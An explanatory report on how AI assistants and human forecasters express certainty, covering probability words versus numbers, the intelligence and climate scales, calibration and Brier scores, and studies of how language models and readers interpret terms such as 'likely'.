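# How AI assistants should communicate degrees of certainty in business and policy forecasts

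## What it means for a forecast to state its certainty

A forecast describes something that may happen and indicates how sure the forecaster is that it will. A weather service gives that certainty as a percentage. AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which use large language models to answer questions in ordinary prose, mostly convey it through their wording. Companies and ministries ask these assistants about interest rates, elections, competitors and demand. Anyone who acts on the answers needs to know which statements would hold up if checked and which are guesses.

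### One memo, written twice

The following memo is invented. A heat pump manufacturer is considering building a plant abroad and asks an AI assistant for a short outlook on the country.

> The central bank's policy interest rate is 4.25%. The bank will cut it within six months, which will make the plant cheaper to finance. Parliament will ratify the regional trade agreement this year, opening the neighbouring markets to duty-free exports. The firm's sales in the country will reach 50 million euros next year. Its main rival will respond by lowering prices.

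Nothing in the grammar separates a figure that anyone can look up from a guess about a competitor's intentions. Here is the same memo with each claim graded:

The policy rate is 4.25%, according to the central bank's latest announcement. The probability of a cut within six months is 80%, because the bank's projections and market prices both point to one. A bad inflation report would lower that figure. The probability of ratification this year is 55%. The count of declared votes is close, and two governing parties have yet to take a position. They meet in two months, and their decision should settle the matter. Judging by the firm's record in similar markets, there is an 80% probability that sales next year will be between 40 and 60 million euros. Any forecast of the rival's price response is speculation, because nothing on record shows how it reacts to a new local plant.

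The first version already had the policy rate right, so no decision changes there. The forecast of a rate cut now leaves a one-in-five chance that borrowing stays expensive, so the finance director should now check that the plant is profitable at 4.25% before signing a floating-rate loan. The sales figure is now a prediction interval, a range said to contain the future value with a given probability. If the remaining 20% splits evenly between the two ends, sales have a one-in-ten chance of falling below 40 million, which is an argument for building in stages. The rival's response is no longer a reason to act, although the firm can still ask whether the plant would survive a price war.

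Ratification matters most, but its probability alone does not settle whether the firm should build now or wait. Suppose the plant gains the firm 30 million euros if parliament ratifies and loses it 20 million if parliament does not. At a 55% chance of ratification, building now is worth 0.55 × 30 − 0.45 × 20 = 7.5 million on average. If waiting for the party meetings costs 1 million and reveals whether parliament will ratify, the firm should wait and build only if the news is good, which is worth 0.55 × 30 − 1 = 15.5 million on average. If the meetings would reveal nothing, the firm should build now at the same 55%, because waiting would only cost it 1 million.

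### Likelihood and confidence in the estimate

Intelligence analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from confidence in the estimate, a concept they have debated for decades. Likelihood is how probable the event is said to be. Confidence is how good the evidence behind that likelihood is, and so how much new information could change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chances at 50%. The analyst may have a rigorous study showing that the race is even, or may not have looked into the race at all.

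Two forecasts can give the same probability on very different evidence. The 50% chance that a tossed coin lands heads is well supported. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people and estimated the probability of heads at 0.500, with a 95% interval from 0.498 to 0.502. (Coins landed on the side they started from 50.8% of the time, so someone who sees the starting side can make a slightly better forecast.) An analyst might also give a 50% chance of a coup in a country whose army no outsider has studied, but one general's defection could raise that figure to 90%. It would be more honest to call the coup figure speculation, meaning a claim that has too little evidence to support a narrow probability or is too vague to check. A near-certain claim, by contrast, has a probability of about 95% or more and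 rests on strong evidence.

The same new evidence can change two identical probabilities by very different amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred observed tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has seen tossed. If every possible bias was equally plausible at the outset, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. Both coins therefore start at 50%, but one more head raises the chance to 50.5% for the well-observed coin and 67% for the unknown coin.

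Philosophers disagree about whether a single probability can adequately represent belief about a coin of unknown bias. Some would use a range of probabilities, in this case everything from 0 to 1. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference between this coin and one known to be fair already shows up in how far each probability would move on new evidence. Ranges are also an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other produce a wide range despite giving plenty of testimony. The dispute matters less for a memo, because on either view a bare "50%" doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

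Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence further, into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. Two presidential decisions show why these distinctions matter. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of ways to get it and delay risked losing the target, so he ordered the raid. In 2007 analysts had been more certain, and in closer agreement, about a Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. President Bush nevertheless held off on a strike, in part because the reactor was years from producing weapons material and more information was easy to collect. The likelihoods alone would have suggested striking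 the reactor and holding off on the raid.

In a survey experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials short scenarios and varied the three aspects of confidence independently. One scenario described a hostage rescue with either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. Each aspect separately affected how the officials judged the proposed action. Written scenarios lack the pressure of real decisions, but the result suggests that professional readers can use information about each aspect when they have it.

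Whether a forecast can combine a high probability with low confidence depends on what "confidence" means. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, accepts "probably" with moderate confidence but calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. Yet Michael Hayden, then CIA director, told Bush something close to that about the al-Kibar reactor. He said it was of course part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgment only with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. He meant that direct evidence was missing and that the conclusion relied on prior beliefs about why a state builds such a reactor. If confidence instead means resistance to new information, the college is nearly right, because a coherent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that forecaster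 expects to hold later. Someone at 97% can therefore allow at most a 6% chance of later dropping to 50% or below. Estimates in the middle of the scale are not limited in this way, so those are the estimates for which a memo most needs to describe its evidence.

A label such as "low confidence" also doesn't show whether the estimate is likely to change. Evidence can be thin and the estimate still stable, because nobody can learn more in time. Friedman and Zeckhauser's example is the risk of war between the United States and China by 2030. The heat-pump firm could not tell from such a label whether to wait for news, but it can from the line about the party meetings. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should name such indicators where appropriate and keep sourced information separate from assumptions and judgments.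 The rules also set a scale of probability words and forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers had found the combination confusing, and according to the National Intelligence University, separating the sentences did not end the confusion.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Nobody can tell from one outcome whether 80% was a good estimate. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the events given an 80% probability should occur. For prediction intervals, one can check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Both checks are imprecise when there are few forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of 20 unrelated events will see between 13 and 19 of them happen about 95% of the time.

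A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts rewards both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

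$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 50% on everything earns 0.25. Suppose the central bank cuts its rate and parliament fails to ratify. The graded memo then scores:

$$(0.80-1)^2 = 0.04 \qquad (0.55-0)^2 = 0.3025$$

$$\text{Brier score} = (0.04 + 0.3025)/2 \approx 0.17$$

The confident memo, read as 100% on both events, scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Had both events happened, it would have scored a perfect 0 and beaten the graded memo, so a few lucky calls prove little. If the true chances are 80% and 55%, the graded memo averages 0.20 over many such cases and the confident one 0.33. Brier warned that a forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best average score only by reporting the probabilities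 they actually believe.

His own example also shows how much resolution can improve the score. It rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored about 0.10. (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, so his published figures are twice these.) Later statisticians showed how to split the score into parts for calibration and resolution.

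The score is the most developed method of checking forecasts, but it doesn't measure the evidence behind them. A 50% forecast earns 0.25 whether it concerns the coin or the coup. The score also can't be applied to the claim about the rival, which gives no date, size of price cut or probability, or to similar business commentary. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems built around language models, excludes such narrative commentary for the same reason.

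### Three ways to mislead a reader

Suppose an executive reads an AI assistant's memo and comes away far too sure that parliament will ratify an agreement. The assistant's estimate may have been wrong, perhaps 90% when agreements in this position pass about half the time. Careful phrasing cannot fix that error, because a memo that reports the estimate accurately still gives the executive the wrong probability.

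A model may have a reasonable estimate but word it badly, writing "will ratify" for something it would have put at 55% if asked for a number. This is a failure of faithfulness, the agreement between the certainty a model expresses and its certainty as measured internally or by repeated sampling. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) use repeated sampling, asking a model the same question many times and counting how often the new answers contradict the original. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which states his occupation flatly but uses "possibly" as a hedge, wording that weakens a claim, for his birth year. The sentence is faithful if every repeated answer agrees on the occupation and only some agree on the year. A faithful statement can still be false,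 as when a model always gives the same wrong year and states it flatly.

Repeated sampling suits facts better than forecasts. A model that consistently puts ratification at 55% could answer "yes" every time it is asked whether ratification will happen, and the sampling measure would record complete certainty. Asking for a probability avoids this problem. More generally, a finding that a model expresses its confidence unfaithfully depends partly on how internal confidence is measured. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three measures of internal confidence to identical outputs from seven models that reason at length before answering, and the measures gave different results for how faithful the models were.

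The last possibility is that the executive reads the memo as a yes even though it gives 55% and describes the evidence properly. Such misreading can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy justifies. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the confidence of three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) with the confidence that 301 participants placed in their answers. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. This alone does not show that they misread the explanations, because the default text may have hidden the models' uncertainty. Rewriting the explanations to match the models' confidence reduced the overestimation, so the wording was partly responsible. But longer explanations also raised participants' confidence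 when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy, which seems to be an error in reading.

An overconfident model that also hedges out of habit may leave its reader with roughly the right impression, because the two faults can cancel. If someone then fixes only one of them, the reader will get the wrong impression. Each fault takes a different kind of study to detect.

Scoring a model's forecasts against outcomes tests whether its probabilities are accurate. The main danger is leakage, because the model's training data may include the outcome, or a search tool may return an article published after the forecast date. Xu and colleagues recommend live tests on questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

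*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models attach to probability words, such as "likely" or "almost certain", with human norms drawn from 20 studies. This comparison shows how a model interprets a word, but the model may use the word differently in its own answers. Liu and Cohan examine how 13 models use hedges. When GPT-5's confidence in new sentences was predicted from the confidence that accompanied the same hedge in one task, the average error was 0.11 for sentences from that task and 0.26 for sentences from other tasks. Auditors of written reports check whether the prose claims more than its cited sources support, but an auditor who has only the text cannot see the model's own estimate.

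Surveys on probability words and experiments with users test how readers interpret expressions of certainty, most cleanly when the researchers control the wording. Training experiments can isolate one fault in a model and try to remove it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to add hedges that reflect how much their repeated answers vary, without changing the spread of those answers. This training improves how a model expresses its uncertainty but not how accurately it estimates the odds.

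## How people read probability words and numbers

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

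In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for fellow intelligence officers, Kent recalls being shaken less by the planner's misreading than by the board members' failure to understand one another. He and another member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions. Their next attempt started from the numbers and had five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The bands left gaps, so there was no phrase for a forecast of 15%, for example.

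Kent left "possible", "may", "might" and "could" out of the table. He wanted to reserve them for matters too important to omit but with too little evidence to support any odds, which is close to the meaning of speculation in this report. So he wanted analysts never to strengthen "possible" with an adjective such as "serious". He thought phrases like "may well" hinted at odds the writer could not defend.

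Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Their best point, which Kent conceded and deplored, was that many readers are poets too and may miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen "probable". Kent gave up on printing the table in the agencies' estimates. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on his years running the CIA's Office of National Estimates, criticizes him instead for believing that analysts would soon forecast world events with scientific accuracy. His case for clear odds doesn't depend on that belief, and people would need clear odds to find out that the analysts were less accurate than he hoped.

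### The number behind each word

The poets' objection is partly a claim about readers, which researchers can test by asking people what number they attach to each expression. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions, and researchers now compare language models with the averages from those studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the people, questions and settings differed, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

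Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" moves an expression about halfway to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

In 2026 Adam Kucharski released *CAPphrase*, a dataset from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated averages of 72.6% for "likely" and 19% for "unlikely". The old rule that "highly" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale predicts 86.3% for "highly likely" and 9.5% for "highly unlikely". The quiz averages were close to this, at 85.3% and 9.2%.

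Individuals disagree a lot despite these steady averages. The median for "likely" was 75%, but one respondent in ten gave 60% or less and one in ten gave 85% or more. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", with a median of 60% and the middle 80% of answers running from 25% to 80%. The phrase is standard in British intelligence reports, and Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that it officially means 40–50% there. Age, country and education explain little of this variation. Americans' estimates, for example, were only about 1.03 times as high as those of British respondents, other things being equal. A company that sends an outlook to thousands of customers can therefore predict the average reading fairly well, but not how any one person, such as its own finance director, will read it.

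Kent reserved "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" for cases where the writer had no odds to offer. In the quiz, however, each had a median of 40%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 15% or 20% up to 60%. Quiz-takers had to give a number, so the results cannot show that readers would supply one unprompted, but they give no sign of a shared understanding that the words carry no odds. An assistant that writes "the rival may cut prices" because it has no idea of the odds could leave one reader thinking of 15% and another of 60%.

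The respondents were volunteers, two-thirds of them from the United Kingdom or the United States, and they saw each phrase without a sentence around it. Context changes the number people assign to a phrase. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, describes studies in which patients read probability words as meaning more risk than clinicians did. In intelligence analysis, people assigned higher numbers to phrases from the lower half of the scale when the phrases described failure than when they described success. A board may therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability in "unlikely to fail" than in "unlikely to succeed."

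### The intelligence scale and the climate scale

Large organisations have tried to set rules for what probability words mean, as Kent wanted to. ODNI's rules for US analysts, known as ICD 203, prescribe seven bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also has seven, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The table compares both sets with Kent's bands and the quiz answers.

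| Phrase | Kent | US intelligence (ODNI) | IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | Quiz median, with middle 80% of answers (Thimons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% | 95% (90–99%) |
| Very likely (Kent and quiz: highly likely) | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% | 90% (75–95%) |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% | 75% (60–85%) |
| About even (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% | 50% (50–50%) |
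| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% | 20% (5–30%) |
| Very unlikely (quiz: highly unlikely) | none | 5–20% | 0–10% | 5% (1–20%) |
| Almost no chance (Kent: almost certainly not; IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% | 2% (1–10%) |

A 60% chance is "likely" on the ODNI scale used by US intelligence agencies but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's climate scale. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the ODNI scale and "likely" on the IPCC's. "Unlikely" can mean 40% on the ODNI scale, although at least nine in ten quiz respondents put it at 30% or less. The heat-pump firm's 55% chance of ratification falls on a boundary of the ODNI scale, so an analyst could call it either "roughly even" or "likely". A reader who took "likely" to mean 75%, the quiz median, would value building now at 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 20 = 17.5 million euros, instead of the 7.5 million implied by the forecaster's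 55%.

The IPCC's bands also overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. This is logically consistent, but it differs from how people use the words in conversation. A reader who sees "likely" will assume that the evidence didn't support "very likely".

Both organisations separate likelihood from confidence in the estimate, and both have had trouble doing so. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, contained unexplained statements of confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to require a check on how analysts express uncertainty. Under the current rules, analysts can base confidence on their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic.

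IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which readers are not supposed to treat as probabilities. Authors should normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and they then don't have to state the confidence level. A likelihood word in an IPCC report therefore also implies that the evidence is good, whereas an intelligence analyst can write "likely" on weak evidence and explain in the next sentence how weak it is.

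Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The 50% coup forecast would get a statement such as "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of a likelihood. That is clearer than Kent's "possible" because it shows what is missing, but readers must know that three vocabularies exist and what each is for. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the lines between the three vocabularies remained unclear.

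### Do readers follow the official scales?

A scale helps only if readers apply it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and asked them to estimate the probability that the authors had intended in each. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

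When the text gave no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the official minimum of 90%, and a quarter of readers put it under 70%. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median, 33%. Adding numerical ranges to the text changed the medians to 24% for "unlikely", 17% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "very likely". The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

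That is a real improvement, but two in five answers still fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some of the sentences were hard to follow, such as one that called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that could confuse anyone. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so confusing grammar is probably not the main explanation.

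The pattern extends beyond one American campus. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar survey of 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. Everywhere, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and including numerical ranges in the text brought their readings nearer to the official meaning. The ranges also made readings in different languages more alike, which matters to any firm that translates its forecasts.

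Another remedy is to redraw the scale to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used survey answers to set a range for "very likely" that starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, while the IPCC's starts at 90%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that about 40% of Australian and British readings matched the redrawn ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of that improvement comes from widening the range. A range from 65% to 100% is three and a half times as wide as one from 90% to 100%, so more answers will fall within it even if readers understand the author no better. A climate scientist who is 95% sure could also no longer use "very likely" to tell readers that the probability is at least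 90%.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ODNI scale, whose bands don't overlap, on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements based on US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. The researchers scored each person's range by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, which scores 53%.

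| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap with it | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The clickable table failed mainly because people rarely used it. Fewer than half opened it even once, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements. Even among these readers, the overlap was only 44%. Long reports commonly explain their vocabulary in an appendix or a note at the front, and these results suggest that most readers will never consult it. Report writers may not follow the definitions either. Dhami and Mandel report that people asked to use an official scale don't use its terms as the rules require, and Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters trained to link phrases to numbers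 still vary when the context changes.

The brackets worked in a test that asked readers what the authors meant while the authors' range was on the screen. The result shows that people notice a number next to a probability word, which is unsurprising. It doesn't show whether they believe the number or act on it.

### What a more precise forecast is worth

Suppose that readers did learn the scale perfectly. They would still lose whatever the forecaster knew beyond the band, and the Brier score gives one measure of that loss. If an event's true chance is *p* and the reader ends up with *q*, the expected score is

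$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by the gap between the two numbers. Suppose a forecaster rightly believes an event has an 80% chance and describes it as "likely" on the ODNI scale. A reader who knows the scale and takes the middle of the band, 67.5%, has an expected score of 0.176 instead of 0.160, about 10% worse. A reader who doesn't know the scale and takes "likely" to mean 60%, as some quiz respondents did, has an expected score of 0.200, which is 25% worse.

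These drawbacks are small if the forecaster cannot tell 80% from 67%, as Kent suspected when he dropped his eleven phrases. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the coarser categories of verbal scales made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions were informative. Dhami and Mandel likewise conclude that coarser scales harm accuracy. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of such events can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, although people asked for probability words produce only five or six.

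Working analysts can also use a finer scale. From 2004 to 2011, the Canadian official Alan Barnes had his intelligence unit put a number out of ten beside each probability word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared Canadian intelligence forecasts with outcomes and found them well calibrated. When the analysts erred, they mostly gave probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified. This is evidence that analysts can use numerical probabilities, though it doesn't show that the numbers made their forecasts accurate.

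An average score can also understate how much precision matters for a particular decision. The heat-pump plant could gain 30 million euros or lose 20 million, so building it pays on average if the chance of ratification is above 40%, assuming that waiting would reveal nothing. On the ODNI scale, "unlikely" covers 20–45%. At 45% the plant gains an average of 2.5 million euros (0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 20), and at 20% it loses an average of 10 million. An analyst who writes "unlikely" can therefore be following the scale correctly without telling the firm whether the chance is above 40%.

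Probability words are also hard to combine. If a project needs two independent events and each has an 80% chance, the project has a 64% chance. If each has a 55% chance, the project has about a 30% chance. A memo that calls both events "likely" in the ODNI sense is consistent with any figure between those two, and few readers will notice that the project itself may be unlikely.

### The case for words

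People who give forecasts generally prefer to use words, even though the people who receive them generally prefer numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this a preference paradox. Words help the speaker because they come more easily and most people find them more natural. Vague words also protect the speaker. A forecaster who said "likely" can keep some credibility if the event doesn't happen, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from the word alone. Speakers become more willing to use numbers as the stakes rise. For example, physicians' preference for words weakens when they describe a drug's more severe side effects.

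Unlike numbers, words can also direct the reader's attention toward an event happening or not happening. "There is a small probability of a strike" makes the reader think about a strike, while "a strike is unlikely" makes the reader think about work continuing as normal, even if both speakers would say 20%. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other participants had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

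Kent saw the same problem as a writer and worried, with good reason, that "improbable" would make a reader dismiss a 30% chance of something dangerous. A word's direction can show what the writer thinks deserves attention, but the reader can't separate that advice from the odds. "There is a 30% chance of a strike, which is high enough to justify a second supplier" states them separately, so the reader can accept the number and reject the advice. Using numbers doesn't remove direction entirely, because the sentence still has to mention either the strike or its absence. The IPCC's guidance suggests stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't where the framing might sway people.

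The most serious objection to numbers is that they can make forecasters seem to know more than they do. Barnes's analysts feared that percentages would look like scientific calculations. He reports that they got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the judgments behind them. In the studies that Dhami and Mandel review, readers initially found forecasters equally credible whether they used words, ranges or exact figures, although how admitting doubt affects trust in an adviser is a broader question. This evidence doesn't prove that readers can tell how well supported a number is, since 50% looks the same for a coin toss as for a coup.

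Switching to a word does not solve that problem, because "roughly even chance" also looks the same for both. A range seems the natural compromise, and the 2009 climate experiment offers some support for it. Readers who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower ranges themselves, so they do notice differences in precision. But readers can easily misunderstand why a range is wide. The width of "likely (55–80%)" comes from a committee's definition of "likely", while the width of "55–80%, because the polls conflict" comes from the evidence. Budescu and colleagues recommend narrowing the standard range whenever the evidence allows, but the width would then be informative only to readers who know about this practice. Recipients often prefer a single figure anyway. For a business memo, it seems better to give one number and a sentence on what supports it and what would change it.

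Some writers also choose words over numbers to help readers who are bad with numbers. Dhami and Mandel think this is a mistake, because such readers can benefit from numerical probabilities too. In the Wintle experiment, more numerate people stayed closer to the official ranges, with a correlation of about 0.25, so numbers don't remove the differences between readers. But using words instead would hardly help less numerate readers, who would then have to guess what the writer meant.

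### A number beside the word

The experiments give good support for printing the number or range next to the probability word every time. A glossary elsewhere in the document helps little. A word alone is adequate only when the difference between, say, 60% and 85% doesn't matter. On this evidence, the heat-pump memo should say that ratification is "roughly even (55%)" and that a rate cut is "likely (80%)", each followed by its reasons. It should give no number for the rival's price response and say that nothing on record supports an estimate. That is safer than writing "may", because readers differ so much over what "may" means.

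A forecast needs to define the event as carefully as the probability. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" higher values when it described a vague event (the "most extreme" hot and cold temperatures) than when it described a precise one (a 4-metre rise in sea level). Other differences between the two sentences may have contributed. Still, readers of "an aggressive response from the rival is likely (70%)" could disagree about what counts as aggressive, even though the probability is precise.

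It is unknown how much money or trouble clearer forecasts would save. Survey respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer, and they read single sentences, often about subjects they have no stake in. An executive reads a whole memo, with a deadline and usually a preferred answer. Someone who can correctly report that the author meant 55% may still treat the forecast as a yes. A manager who would write 65% for "likely" in a survey might instead ask a colleague what the word meant, as the State Department planner did in 1951, before spending any money. To find out, researchers would have to send managers the same forecast in different, randomly assigned formats and record what they then bought, built or postponed.

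## What language models mean by words such as likely

Someone who reads "a rate cut is likely" in an AI assistant's memo can ask what "likely" means and will get a number, perhaps 75%. That number shows how the model translates the word. The model may have worked it out afterwards from the word alone, so the answer doesn't show that the model put the chance at 75% when it wrote the memo.

Researchers test whether a model can translate between words such as "likely" and numerical probabilities, and they separately test whether the wording of its own answers matches how certain it is.

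### From a word to a number

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* covers 19 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" very close to 0, 50 and 100. The models differed most from one another on "possible", which people also interpret differently. Their average for it was 51%, compared with 37% in the human surveys.

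Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did, for both "likely" and "unlikely". The gap was about two points larger for negative words, but that difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85% for people and 96% for the models. Exact opposites would add up to 100%, so the models treat the two words more like opposites than people do. Part of the gap may come from the human benchmark, which Mosteller and Youtz published in 1990, because the human averages for the same words in the 2026 online quiz add up to about 92%.

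If a model uses "unlikely" to mean what it reports in this test, people will think the risk is lower than the model estimated. To test whether models convert consistently between numbers and words, the researchers gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represents. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the starting number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6.

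Some error is unavoidable because many numbers share one word. With *k* evenly spaced levels, the average error is at least 25/*k*, or 3.6 points for a seven-word scale. Answering 50 every time gives an average error of 25 points. Four models did worse than that: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The error was 5.0 points for GPT-5.4, 9.0 for its mini version and 26.8 for nano. A company that moves its reports to a cheaper model may therefore get the same vocabulary, but with words that convey probabilities much less accurately.

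Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more uniform, but it increased the differences between models and produced strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50% or even 90%. The open model gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% in one trial because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

Older models similarly agree with people on expressions near certainty or even odds, but differ on those in between. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), a preprint of work later published in *npj Complexity*, compared several models with 123 survey respondents on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by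 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely".

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also moved the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The Chinese phrases may not be exact equivalents, so these shifts aren't necessarily a fault in the models. Still, a firm that publishes the same outlook in both languages should not assume that both versions convey the same odds.

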